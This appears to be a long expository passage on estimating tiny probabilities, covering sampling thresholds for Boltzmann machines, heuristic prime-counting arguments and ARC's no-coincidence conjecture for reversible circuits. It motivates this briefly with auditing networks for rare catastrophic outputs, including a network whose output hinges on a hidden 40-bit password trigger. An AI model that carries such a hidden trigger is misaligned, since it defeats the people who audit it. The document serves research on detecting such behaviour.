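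Feng, Guo and Yang (2026), in *Rapid mixing in positively weighted restricted Boltzmann machines*, proved a similar result for the sampler people use to train RBMs, which redraws the two layers in turn. For units that are 0 or 1, it needs only a power of log n rounds if no bias is negative and every nonzero weight is above some positive constant, however large the weights are. They describe approximation with negative weights as NP-hard, but the theorems they cite are about general graphs, and an RBM's graph is bipartite. Swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 for every hidden unit makes all the negative weights positive, but the biases may then favor different values. Liu and Yin note that the ferromagnetic Ising model with mixed biases is equivalent to #BIS, so its difficulty is unresolved.

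In an RBM, comparing the probabilities of two outputs is easy because Z cancels. But *Going deep, reaching further* (Reinhart and De les Coves, 2026) shows that some machines with more layers can efficiently represent distributions for which even the unnormalized probabilities are #P-hard to compute. No RBM of reasonable size can represent these distributions unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

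### Thresholds that depend on the weights

Kwon, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *A phase transition in sampling from Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, found an exact threshold for a simple RBM with n visible and n hidden units, each 0 or 1, no biases, and the same weight c/n on every connection. The layer-by-layer sampler needs about log n rounds if c is above roughly −5.87, a polynomial number at that value, and exponentially many below it. An earlier general guarantee of fast sampling, by Christopher Tosh, applies when the largest sum of absolute weights into any visible unit, multiplied by the largest such sum into any hidden unit, is less than 4. For this machine, this requires c to be between −2 and 2.

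But this is a threshold for the sampler and not for the problem. Because all the connections are identical, we can group configurations by the number k of visible units that are on, which gives

Z = Σ (n choose k)(1 + e^(ck/n))ⁿ, summed over k from 0 to n.

A computer can add these n + 1 terms quickly for any c.

For general Boltzmann machines without hidden units, approximating the partition function can become NP-hard once the spectral width of the weight matrix, the difference between its largest and smallest eigenvalues, passes 1. Glauber dynamics is fast when the width is below 1. *Critical window for approximate counting in dense Ising models* (Galanis, Štefankovič and Vigoda, 2026) proves that, for any fixed ε > 0, the problem with N units is NP-hard for some matrices whose width exceeds 1 by at most N^(−1/2+ε). This nearly matches the best algorithms, which work for widths up to a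 constant multiple of N^(−1/2) above 1. The proof again reduces from MAX-CUT, with groups of mutually attracting units as the switches.

NP-hardness is about the worst matrices, but there is evidence that less contrived ones are hard too. *Optimality of Glauber dynamics for general-purpose Ising model sampling* (Kunisky, 2023) showed that an efficient sampler for widths slightly above 1 could be used to detect a type of hidden pattern in random data that many researchers believe is infeasible to detect. *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models* (Risteski and Vuong, 2026) examined whether examples help, using models just above the threshold whose typical configurations encode messages with valid digital signatures. Producing a new one amounts to forging a signature. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do this reliably, even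 if it knows all the weights and has polynomially many samples. The outputs of any efficient algorithm will almost always either repeat signed messages from the samples or be configurations that the model almost never produces.

### What would play the part of L and D in a trained network

In these models, the threshold is roughly a limit on the number of neighbors times the strength of each one's effect. In the hard-core model with large D, L × D has to stay below about e. If N units all connect to one another with weight β/N, β has to stay below 1. In a trained Boltzmann machine, the number of connections per unit corresponds to D and the size of the weights to L, while the spectral width combines the two. For an RBM with values 1 and −1, the width is twice the largest singular value of the matrix of weights between the layers. If an auditor computed that singular value and found it below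 1/2, sampling and estimating Z would both be easy. A larger value would not show whether they are easy or hard, because the matrices in the hardness proof are not those of RBMs.

The analogy is much weaker for language models. A language model computes the probability of each next token by dividing by a sum over its vocabulary, which for GPT-2 has 50,257 terms. This sum is a partition function, but it is small enough to compute exactly. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the exact probability of any given reply to a given prompt, so the obstacle that Long and Servedio found doesn't arise. The hard part is summing these probabilities over all inputs, or over all the replies that count as catastrophic.

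We could still write that sum as a partition function by giving each input the weight e^(βs), where s is the network's score for the bad output. As β grows, the sum concentrates on the inputs with the highest scores, much as a large L favors large independent sets. The analogue of D is less clear. One candidate is the number of clauses or gates in which each variable appears, but a small value doesn't make counting easy. In any CNF formula, we can replace each occurrence of a variable with its own copy and add a ring of two-literal clauses that forces the copies to agree. Each copy then appears in only three clauses, and the number of satisfying assignments is unchanged. Another candidate is the number of earlier tokens that can affect a given token, but in a standard transformer every earlier token can.

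Fading influence isn't a reliable guide to whether p is easy to estimate, either. In the network with a 40-bit password, any one of those bits can decide the output once the other 39 match, yet anyone who knows the password can see immediately that p = 2⁻⁴⁰. No known theorem gives a threshold like L_c for trained feedforward networks or transformers, and there is no simple test of their weights, like the one for RBMs, that guarantees p is easy to estimate.

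## Primes and the digits of pi: heuristic arguments in number theory

Weitz could estimate tiny probabilities from a graph's structure because he proved that distant vertices have little effect. Nobody has such a theorem for most networks, so an estimate deduced from the weights has to rest partly on assumptions, just as the estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for SHA-256 assumes that the output bits behave like coin flips. Number theorists have made estimates of this kind for over a century and can often check the results. For example, they can predict how many pairs of primes below a trillion differ by 2, then count the pairs by computer.

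### The normality of pi

A number is normal if every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in random digits. In the long run, each digit appears a tenth of the time, each pair of digits a hundredth of the time, and so on. Timothy Gowers's *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023) uses π as one of its main examples. Mathematicians are extremely confident that π is normal, but when Gowers wrote, nobody could even rule out that all its digits are 0 or 1 from some point on.

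Gowers justifies this confidence by arguing that if π were not normal, there would have to be a reason for the bias, and that almost every reason he can imagine would produce a bias that shows up clearly within the first million digits. The 62.8 trillion digits computed by then showed no sign of one. A million digits are enough to detect a crude bias. The share of 3s in a million random digits has a standard deviation of about 0.03 percentage points around 10%, so a share of 11% would be 33 standard deviations too high.

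The second step is less secure, because some patterns change only at very large numbers. Gowers's example is e^(π√163), which looks like a whole number to twelve decimal places but is not one. This pattern lasts a long time and then stops, whereas for π to fail to be normal, a pattern would have to start after trillions of patternless digits. It is hard to imagine what could cause that.

The first step relies on what Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle: "If an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics ..." The reason need not be a proof. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes it as something a person could say that would make sense of 3s making up 11% of π's digits. On this view, "π is probably normal" means there is probably no reason for π not to be normal. Gowers also suggests, crediting a similar remark by Don Zagier, that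 bigger coincidences are on average easier to explain.

The principle applies only when the coincidence is outrageous and the statement is reasonably natural. Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰, added them to 1,000,000 and got 1,006,441, which is prime. Only about 7% of numbers in that range are prime, but nobody would look for a reason why this one is.

### Twin primes

The prime number theorem says that about one in log N numbers near N is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Near a trillion, this is one in 27.6. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability about 1/(log n)². Adding up these probabilities for every n up to a trillion gives an estimate of 1.417 billion pairs. The true number is 1,870,585,220, 32% more than the estimate.

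The estimate is too low because it ignores divisibility. If the parities of n and n + 2 were independent, both numbers would be odd a quarter of the time. In fact they are both odd half the time, because they always have the same parity, so we should multiply the estimate by 2. For divisibility by 3, independence gives a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 that neither number is a multiple. The true probability is 1/3, because n has to leave remainder 2, so we multiply by 3/4. For any larger prime p, the true probability that p divides neither number is 1 − 2/p, while independence gives (1 − 1/p)², so the correction is

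(1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)² = p(p − 2)/(p − 1)².

This is 15/16 for p = 5 and 35/36 for p = 7, and it quickly approaches 1 as p grows. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published the resulting formula in 1923. The table gives its estimates for pairs below a trillion.

| Primes accounted for | Total correction | Estimated pairs (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1.417 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.833 |
| 2, 3 | 1.5 | 2.125 |
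| 2, 3, 5 | 1.406 | 1.992 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 1.367 | 1.937 |
| all | 1.3203 | 1.87056 |
| (actual count) | | 1.87059 |

The final estimate is off by about 25,000 pairs, or 0.0014%. It still depends on the assumption that primality is independent in every other respect. When Gowers wrote, nobody had proved even that there are infinitely many twin primes.

Ignoring a correlation can cause a much larger error than this. For primes that differ by 1, the uncorrected estimate is again 1.417 billion pairs below a trillion. The correct answer is one pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighboring numbers is even. Accounting for this makes the correction factor for p = 2 zero, so the estimate becomes zero too.

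### Sums of two primes

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes. To estimate the number of ways to write an even number n as such a sum, we can assume that x and n − x are prime independently and add up 1/(log x · log(n − x)) over all x. For n = 1,000,000 this gives about 6,154, which counts each pair twice, so the estimate is about 3,077 pairs, while the true number is 5,402.

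The same kind of correction works here. If a prime p does not divide n, it can't divide both x and n − x, so the factor is the same as for twin primes. If p divides n, it divides n − x exactly when it divides x, so the probability that it divides neither is 1 − 1/p instead of 1 − 2/p. This multiplies the estimate by a further (p − 1)/(p − 2). For p = 3 this factor is 2, and Gowers notes that multiples of 3 do have about twice as many representations as other even numbers. The only odd prime that divides a million is 5, so the total correction is 1.3203 × 4/3 = 1.760. The estimate becomes 5,417, within 0.3% of the true count.

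Gowers finds this agreement much more convincing than the fact that Goldbach's conjecture holds up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Beyond that point, the formula predicts more than 10¹⁵ representations for every even number. Under the randomness assumption behind the formula, the probability that some larger even number has none is less than e^(−10¹⁵). A counterexample n would require what Gowers calls a conspiracy, in which n − p is never prime when p is prime.

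Such estimates can mislead when solutions come in families. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), cites a heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem that Erdős and Ulam gave in 1971. In a simple version, a and b are both of size about T. There are roughly T² such pairs, and the sums aᵏ + bᵏ are of size about Tᵏ, where kth powers are roughly Tᵏ⁻¹ apart. We therefore expect about T³⁻ᵏ solutions of aᵏ + bᵏ = cᵏ at this size. For k = 4 this is 1/T, which shrinks fast enough that the expected total is finite. For k = 3 it is a constant for every doubling of T, which suggests infinitely many solutions, but Euler showed that there are none. The estimate fails because solutions of cubic equations like this one are not independent, and one solution can usually be used to construct infinitely many others. For example, a³ + b³ = 9c³ has the solution 1 + 8 = 9 and infinitely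 many more. The estimate can therefore be reasonable as an average over many cubic equations even if it is wrong for each of them.

### Heuristic estimators

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) tried to turn this way of reasoning into a general method. The presumption of independence treats two quantities as independent until someone gives an argument to the contrary, so the estimated average of a product is the product of the averages. They credit Terence Tao with stating the principle in essentially this form in 2012, when he used it to support the abc conjecture.

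Their proposed formalization is a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a list of heuristic arguments and returns an estimate of the expression's value. For twin primes, the expression would be the number of pairs below a trillion, and each argument would describe the correlation caused by one prime. The estimator returns 1.417 billion with an empty list and 2.125 billion with the arguments for 2 and 3.

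A heuristic argument differs from a proof because a later argument can overturn its conclusion. It also differs from sampling. The Hardy-Littlewood estimate, for example, comes from reasoning about divisibility, without counting any twin primes.

Christiano and colleagues list conditions that a coherent estimator should satisfy. One natural condition is linearity, meaning that the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates. Another is respect for proofs, meaning that a proof about a quantity should constrain its estimate. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimates for some class of expressions were 10% too low, it should already have raised them.

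Whether a good estimator exists is their main open problem. It would have to accept the intuitively valid uses of the presumption of independence and reject spurious ones, and a simple version they describe is inadequate. Even valid arguments can mislead if someone presents only some of them. Adjusting only for divisibility by 2 makes the twin prime estimate 51% too high, and adjusting only for divisibility by 3 makes it 43% too low, though both adjustments are valid. In terms of estimators, Gowers's principle becomes the claim that every mathematical expression has some heuristic argument that adequately explains it.

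### Two surprises and their reasons

The value of e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925..., which is 7.5 × 10⁻¹³ less than a whole number. As Gowers explains, the number has a natural series expansion that begins 640320³ + 744, and all the remaining terms are tiny. The next term is about −196884/e^(π√163), or −7.5 × 10⁻¹³, which accounts for the gap. The expansion comes from a function in number theory that takes whole-number values at certain points, and 163 is the largest number that gives such a point of the simplest kind. Other near misses can be predicted in the same way. For example, e^(π√67) is less than 5280³ + 744 by about 196884/5280³, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, as predicted.

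The other surprise is Chebyshev's bias. Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and in the long run the two remainders are equally common. But Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that when the primes up to a given number are counted, those with remainder 3 are usually slightly ahead. *Chebyshev's bias and generalized Riemann hypothesis* (Alamadhi, Planat and Solé, 2011) gives 26,861 as the first point where those with remainder 1 take the lead.

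The reason is that the quantity that splits evenly includes powers of primes as well as primes, with each square of a prime counting as half a prime. The square of an odd number always leaves remainder 1, so these squares all fall into the first class, and the primes in that class have to be slightly rarer to compensate. The 167 odd primes below 1,000 have squares below a million, so among primes below a million the second class should lead by half of 167, or about 84, on average. It actually leads by 147 (39,322 to 39,175), which is within the normal range of fluctuations around 84.

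### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis covers

Those fluctuations depend on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which encodes the distribution of all primes, and of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, which encode how primes are distributed among remainders. Each zero contributes a wave to the error in the corresponding prime count. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, which would keep any wave from growing much faster than √x. The generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH) is the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions.

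On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude and written in the proof language Lean. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the original hypothesis and did not mention the generalized one. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports successful checks of all five theorems in the release, which also cover Dirichlet L-functions. The original proof has about 17 million lines, and a version that Luke Sernau and colleagues posted on November 25 has about 76,000.

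The Alignment Research Center wrote before the proof that Chebyshev's bias had a heuristic explanation but only a conditional proof. Whether that remains true depends on how one states the bias:

- **Chebyshev's own claim.** If each prime p has weight e^(−cp), the lead of the second class grows without limit as c approaches zero. Fiorilli (2012), in *Highly biased prime number races*, notes that this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis for a single Dirichlet L-function, so it is now proved.
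- **Primes weighted by 1/√p.** Hayani (2025), in *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence*, deduced from GRH that the second class leads for 100% of x, in the sense that the exceptions make up a vanishing share. This is also now unconditional.
- **Plain counts.** Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated in 1994 that the second class leads about 99.59% of the time, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their proof assumes both GRH and linear independence, which says that the heights of the zeros satisfy no linear equation with rational coefficients. The November proof does not cover linear independence, so the 99.59% figure is still conditional.

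The Riemann hypothesis is a success for heuristic reasoning. Gowers points out that it is equivalent to the claim that the error in the prime number theorem is about as large as it would be if the primes were random. Writing as a non-expert in 2023, he gave the hypothesis at least a 90% chance of being true.

### Conjectures that turned out to be false

Several conjectures with strong numerical support have failed. Most of them were wrong guesses and did not leave an outrageous coincidence that nobody could explain, which would have been evidence against the no-coincidence principle.

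The Mertens conjecture concerns a running total that adds 1 for each number with an even number of distinct prime factors, subtracts 1 for each number with an odd number of them, and skips numbers divisible by a square larger than 1. Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897 that the total up to n never reaches √n in size for n greater than 1. Computer searches have found no exception up to 10¹⁶, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that one exists. The presumption of independence correctly predicts that the conjecture fails, because if the signs were coin flips, the total would exceed √n in size for about one n in five. The conjecture holds for so long because the total divided by √n is roughly a sum of waves, one for each zero of the zeta function. The first wave has a height of only 0.18, so many waves have to line up before the sum can reach 1.

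George Pólya asked a similar question in 1919. He conjectured that for every n from 2 onward, at most half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an even number of prime factors, counting repeated factors. The conjecture first fails at n = 906,150,257. The bias toward an odd number of factors is real and has a cause much like that of Chebyshev's bias, but the fluctuations occasionally exceed it.

In prime races too, people saw a genuine bias and wrongly guessed that it would always hold. *Sums of two squares are strongly biased towards quadratic residues* (2021) recounts that Knapowski and Turán conjectured in 1962 that the second class leads for 100% of x even in plain counts. Jerzy Kaczorowski refuted this, assuming GRH. In another race, the standard estimate li(x) exceeds the number of primes up to x for every x anyone has tested, but Alamadhi and colleagues put the first exception near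 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

Maier's theorem is a more direct problem for the presumption of independence. In the simplest random model, due to Harald Cramér, each number n is prime with probability 1/log n, independently of the others. The model predicts that every interval of length (log x)³ near a large x contains about (log x)² primes. Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that infinitely many such intervals contain more primes than predicted by a fixed percentage, and infinitely many contain fewer by a fixed percentage. In his proof, N is a multiple of every prime up to z, so N + m has a prime factor up to z exactly when m does. Small values of m avoid such factors at a rate that differs from the long-run average. The estimate failed because it ignored this correlation, and the repair is again to account for divisibility. Gowers says that the random model has "one or two subtle exceptions", all well understood.

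The bunkbed conjecture, from the 1980s, is about two copies of a graph, one above the other, with some of the matching vertices joined and edges deleted at random. The conjecture was that a vertex is at least as likely to stay connected to another vertex on its own level as to that vertex's copy on the other level. It was based on an intuition about distance, not a probability estimate. In 2024, Nikita Gladkov, Igor Pak and Aleksandr Zimin found a counterexample with 7,222 vertices, in which the two probabilities differ by less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰, too little for any simulation to detect. The counterexample was not an accident, because they built it from smaller parts designed to reverse the inequality.

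The Jacobian conjecture, which a counterexample refuted in July 2026, is harder to classify. It says that a polynomial map from n complex variables to n complex variables has a polynomial inverse whenever the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a nonzero constant. In a counterexample, every nonconstant term of the determinant must cancel, which looks like a coincidence, and two points must have the same image. Multiplying out the determinant proves that the terms cancel, but it may not give a satisfying reason. But as a general claim, the conjecture was another wrong guess, since it never followed from an estimate that treated the terms as independent.

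### How far the evidence carries over to circuits

These examples support Gowers's principle less strongly than they seem to, because they are not a random sample. Coincidences with good explanations end up in textbooks, while unexplained ones tend to be forgotten or dismissed as numerology. It is also unclear what would refute the principle, since failing to find a reason doesn't show that there is none. For example, the fact that e^π − π is about 19.9991 was long a stock example of a coincidence without a reason, but it has at least a partial one. The terms (8πk² − 2)e^(−πk²), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, add up to exactly 1, and the first term is about 0.9997. So e^π is close to 8π − 2, which is close to π + 20 because 7π is close to 22.

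Not every true statement needs a reason. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that reversing the digits of a power of 2 never gives a power of 5, apart from the trivial case of 1. This is very likely true because powers of 5 are so rare among large numbers, but there may be no proof. Only a counterexample would call for an explanation, since Dyson's claim is that an unlikely event never happens.

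Hilton argues that a measure of surprise should account for the number of bits needed to state a pattern, since anyone who searches 2ᵏ patterns should expect to find one that had probability 2⁻ᵏ of arising by chance. The chance that a random number is as close to a whole number as e^(π√163) is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹², or 39 bits of surprise. Picking 163 from the numbers up to 1,024 uses 10 bits, and picking the form e^(π√n) from about a thousand equally simple forms uses another 10. That leaves 19 bits, or odds of about one in half a million, which is still surprising. By the same measure, the closeness of e^π − π to a whole number has only about 9 bits of surprise, and stating the formula could easily use them all.

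Chebyshev's bias is less surprising than it first appears. There are about 2,900 odd primes below 26,861. If a coin flip assigned each one to one of the two classes, the chance that the second class would never fall behind in that range would be about 1.5%, which is only 6 bits of surprise. It would be far more surprising for the second class to lead 99.59% of the time in the long run, measured on a logarithmic scale, since coin flips would put each class ahead half the time. But nobody could have observed that long-run lead directly.

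Measurement is much harder for circuits. The primes can be defined in one sentence, whereas a circuit with 1,000 gates takes roughly 20,000 bits to describe if each gate's two inputs can come from any of about 1,000 wires. Someone could search through such circuits until one had a property with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the search would be the only explanation for the coincidence. Gowers avoids this problem by restricting his principle to natural statements, but "natural" has no obvious meaning for an arbitrary circuit. The Alignment Research Center's formal conjecture instead uses a property so improbable that, even among so many circuits, none would be expected to have it by chance.

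The center notes that Goldbach's conjecture can be written as a statement about a family of circuits, one for each size of number, that check whether two numbers are prime and have the right sum. These circuits are highly regular, and mathematicians have studied the structure behind them for generations. The twin prime estimate is accurate because a short list of correlations captures nearly everything that matters. A trained network, by contrast, might need as many correlations as it has weights, and an arbitrary circuit might have no useful list. Gowers's principle also allows reasons of any length, but a fast program can check only short explanations.

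## Random reversible circuits: the computational no-coincidence conjecture

Turning Gowers's principle into a mathematical statement requires defining both an outrageous coincidence and a reason for it. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center defined both for circuits in 2023, and Eric Neyman published their version in February 2025. In their version, the coincidence is that a circuit never produces a pattern that it should produce many times, and the reason is a short string that a fast program can check.

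The circuits are reversible, meaning that every gate gives different outputs for different inputs. NOT is reversible, but AND is not, because three of its four possible inputs give 0. The Toffoli gate, which flips its third bit exactly when the first two are both 1, is reversible and can be used to compute AND. A reversible circuit applies reversible gates to a fixed set of wires, so each possible output comes from exactly one input.

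### The statement

Let C be a reversible circuit on 3n wires, which turns 3n bits into 3n bits. We can call an input a hit if it ends in n zeros and C's output also ends in n zeros. C has the property P(C) if it has no hits. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, that takes C and an advice string π and satisfies two conditions:

- If C has P, then V(C, π) = 1 for some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C.
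- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V does not accept any such π.

The same verifier has to work for every n, but each circuit can have its own advice. The conjecture requires only that this advice exist, and there may be no practical way to find it. V can also accept some circuits that have hits, so its acceptance is evidence for P(C), not proof.

To make "random" concrete, the Alignment Research Center suggests a circuit with n² layers. Each layer randomly divides the 3n wires into groups of three and applies to each group a gate chosen at random from the 8! = 40,320 reversible gates on three bits. For n = 10, the circuit has 30 wires and 1,000 gates.

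### How unlikely the coincidence is

Suppose a random reversible circuit behaves like a completely random permutation of the 3n-bit strings. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each is a hit with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we expect 2ⁿ hits. Treating the inputs as independent, which is nearly right, the probability of no hits at all is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros, and each is a hit with probability 1/1,024. So we expect 1,024 hits, and the chance of none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

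When n is large, the true share of circuits with P is greater than e^(−2ⁿ). The circuit with a NOT gate on every wire has P, because it turns n zeros at the end of an input into n ones, and the probability that a random circuit is exactly this one is already greater than e^(−2ⁿ). The calculation instead measures how surprising P would be in a circuit with no relevant structure.

These odds are low enough to offset the number of possible circuits only if n is large enough. Specifying one of the 1,000-gate circuits above takes about 21,000 bits, so there are roughly 10⁶⁴⁰⁰ of them. If they all behaved like random permutations, about 10⁵⁹⁷⁰ would have P by luck, so n = 10 is too small for the argument to work. At n = 20, specifying a circuit takes about 186,000 bits, while the probability of no hits is about 2^(−1,500,000), so we would expect no circuit to have P by luck. The expected number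 of such circuits falls below one at around n = 16, and then shrinks quickly because 2ⁿ grows faster than any polynomial.

Much larger circuits, with on the order of 2ⁿ gates, could again have P by chance. They don't contradict the conjecture, because V's time limit grows with the size of the circuit, and for circuits this large V can try all 2²ⁿ relevant inputs within that limit.

### Do random reversible circuits look random?

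The estimate depends on the idea that a random reversible circuit resembles a random permutation. In *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*, Gay, He and colleagues (2025) prove a limited version of this for brickwork circuits, in which gates are arranged in a fixed pattern and each acts on three neighboring wires. With N wires and about N × k² layers, ignoring logarithmic factors, a random circuit of this kind is within 2^(−Nk) of k-wise independence, meaning that its outputs on any k different inputs are distributed almost like k different random strings.

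The case k = 2 is enough to prove that P is rare in these circuits. The mean number of hits is 2ⁿ, and pairwise independence makes the variance at most about 2ⁿ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of no hits is at most about 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ)² = 2⁻ⁿ, which is about one in a thousand for n = 10 and one in 10³⁰ for n = 100. This bound is far weaker than e^(−2ⁿ), but it requires no unproved assumption. A larger k gives a smaller bound but requires more layers.

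Nobody has proved the full claim that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom permutations. No polynomial-time program can distinguish a pseudorandom permutation from a truly random one by looking at inputs and outputs. Proving k-wise independence for ever larger k would not be enough, because a polynomial-time program may look at any polynomial number of outputs, and covering all such programs this way would take circuits of more than polynomial size. But Gay and colleagues report that every known efficient attack fails against permutations built from small gates once they are approximately 4-wise independent. Shlomo Hoory and colleagues conjectured in 2005 that this degree of independence, with a small enough error, always makes such permutations pseudorandom.

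### Versions that did not work

ARC's first attempt used ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the coincidence was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. This failed for two reasons. One is that V can run the circuit on a few inputs and accept if the output is always 1. Every circuit with the property passes, while one that behaves like a random function passes twenty such tests with probability below one in a million. The conjecture would then be true even if V received no advice.

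The other reason is that random circuits of this kind often don't behave like random functions. AND and OR gates lose information, and once two inputs produce the same values on all the wires in one layer, they agree in every later layer. In a deep enough random circuit, nearly all inputs merge in this way and the output is constant. About half of these circuits might then output 1 on every input, so it wouldn't be a coincidence when one does.

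The second attempt used circuits that have 2n input bits and n output bits and never output all zeros. The sampling verifier fails here because a random function would output all zeros on about 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ inputs, so each test would find such an input with probability only 2⁻ⁿ. The merging problem remained. Reversible circuits solve it because their gates never map two different states to the same state.

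Before turning to reversible circuits, ARC tried a simpler setting, which Hilton describes as a useful exercise. A random graph has three groups of n vertices, and each pair of vertices from different groups is connected with probability n^(−1/2). With n = 10,000, the graph has about three million edges and a million triangles, and the standard deviation of the triangle count is about 2,000. Having well over n^1.75 triangles (ten million here) would be an outrageous coincidence. The no-coincidence statement is that a verifier can recognize every such graph, using advice no longer than a constant times the number of edges, and almost never accepts a random graph. The verifier must also run in linear time, since with polynomial time it could count the triangles.

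This version is true. Hilton's hint for a more general case is to write the count as the trace of a product of matrices. For triangles, let A, B and C be the three tables of 0s and 1s that record the edges between the groups, with the average density subtracted from every entry. Apart from terms that depend only on the number of edges at each vertex, which V can compute directly, the number of triangles is the trace of ABC. This trace is at most the largest singular value of A times the square roots of the sums of squared entries in B and in C. For a typical graph, these three factors are around n^0.25, n^0.75 and n^0.75, so their product is around n^1.75. A graph with far more triangles must therefore have an unusual number of edges, which V can count, or an unusually large singular value, which V can check using a pair of vectors in the advice.

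Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to longer polygons and to permanents. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to be informative, because one kind of structure accounts for every coincidence. Circuits, by contrast, can compute anything, so they may satisfy P for many unrelated reasons.

### Why P is hard to check

A single hit proves that P(C) is false, so deciding P is in coNP. It is also coNP-hard, by a reduction from satisfiability. Let F be a circuit with n input bits and one output bit. Build a reversible circuit C′ whose input consists of three n-bit blocks, x, y and z:

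C′(x, y, z) = (x, y, z) if F(x) = 1

C′(x, y, z) = (x, y, NOT z) if F(x) = 0

C′ is reversible because x passes through unchanged, so applying C′ a second time undoes it. An input that ends in n zeros has z = 00...0. If F(x) = 1, the output also ends in n zeros, so the input is a hit. If F(x) = 0, the output ends in n ones. Therefore P(C′) is true exactly when F is unsatisfiable. (ARC's footnote has "satisfiable" here, which is a slip, since it would make the problem NP-hard instead of coNP-hard.)

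Building C′ from three-bit gates is harder because a reversible circuit can't discard intermediate results. One solution is to start from a 3-SAT formula, store partial results in the y block, and then restore y. If y is too short, we can add dummy variables to the formula.

Jordan (2013) proved in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* that it is coNP-complete to decide whether two reversible circuits built from Toffoli gates compute the same function on all their wires.

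### The difference between 99% and 100%

If V had to reject every circuit with a hit, whatever the advice, then any advice V accepted would be a short, quickly checkable proof of P(C). Every circuit with P would have such a proof, which would put a coNP-complete problem in NP, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, such a verifier exists. The 100% version is therefore equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists, including those at ARC, think is false.

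For this equivalence, "random circuits" has to mean random circuits for which P is false. Otherwise the 100% version would require V to both accept and reject circuits with P. At 99%, the two readings are equivalent as long as the share of circuits with P tends to zero, which the 2⁻ⁿ bound shows for brickwork circuits.

ARC expects the 99% version to be true even though NP and coNP probably differ, because V only has to detect that a circuit is unusual in a way that might give it P. For example, V could count the gates of each type and accept any circuit in which the proportions are far from what random choice would produce. V can also handle the circuits in the coNP-hardness proof. The advice can describe how to build C′ from F, and V can accept every circuit built this way without determining whether F is satisfiable, because such circuits are a negligible share of random ones.

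Some false acceptances are probably unavoidable. ARC's example is a circuit that leaves its first n wires unchanged and has no visible structure on the other 2n. If the input ends in n zeros, only n of the bits on those 2n wires can vary, so there are 2ⁿ relevant cases, each with probability 2⁻ⁿ of being a hit. The expected number of hits is one, and the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every circuit of this type that has P. The idle wires may be the only structure these circuits have, and the other 63% have it too, in which case V would also accept circuits without P.

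### What a verifier could look for

One possible verifier uses compression. Suppose circuits of a given size are written as L-bit strings, and every such string describes a different, equally likely circuit. Let V accept C if the advice is a program of at most L − 8 bits that prints C within some fixed polynomial time. There are fewer than 2^(L−7) programs that short, so V accepts fewer than 1 in 128 circuits, which satisfies the 99% condition.

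It is unclear whether every circuit with P would have acceptable advice. If at most one circuit in 2ⁿ has P, then each circuit with P can be identified by its position among them, such as "the 57th circuit with P", using about n fewer bits than writing it out. But finding a circuit from its position means checking one circuit after another for P, which takes exponential time with any known method. The conjecture would follow if each circuit with P also had a short program that prints it quickly.

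The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes certain types of compression as the current best guess for how to communicate structure. It calls this part of ARC's work half-baked because the researchers do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

### Amplifying the conjecture

The 99% figure is somewhat arbitrary. ARC suspects that it could be replaced by all but an exponentially small share of circuits, or by any fixed percentage below 100% if the advice and running time may grow with the percentage. De Bona showed that the second version follows from the original conjecture under an extra assumption.

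A false alarm is a circuit that has a hit but that V accepts with some advice. A hit and the advice that makes V accept together prove that a circuit is a false alarm, so recognizing false alarms is in NP. Because deciding whether a circuit has a hit is NP-complete, there is a fast translation f that turns every false alarm into a circuit with a hit and every other circuit into a circuit with P. The amplified verifier requires two pieces of advice, one that makes V accept C and one that makes V accept f(C).

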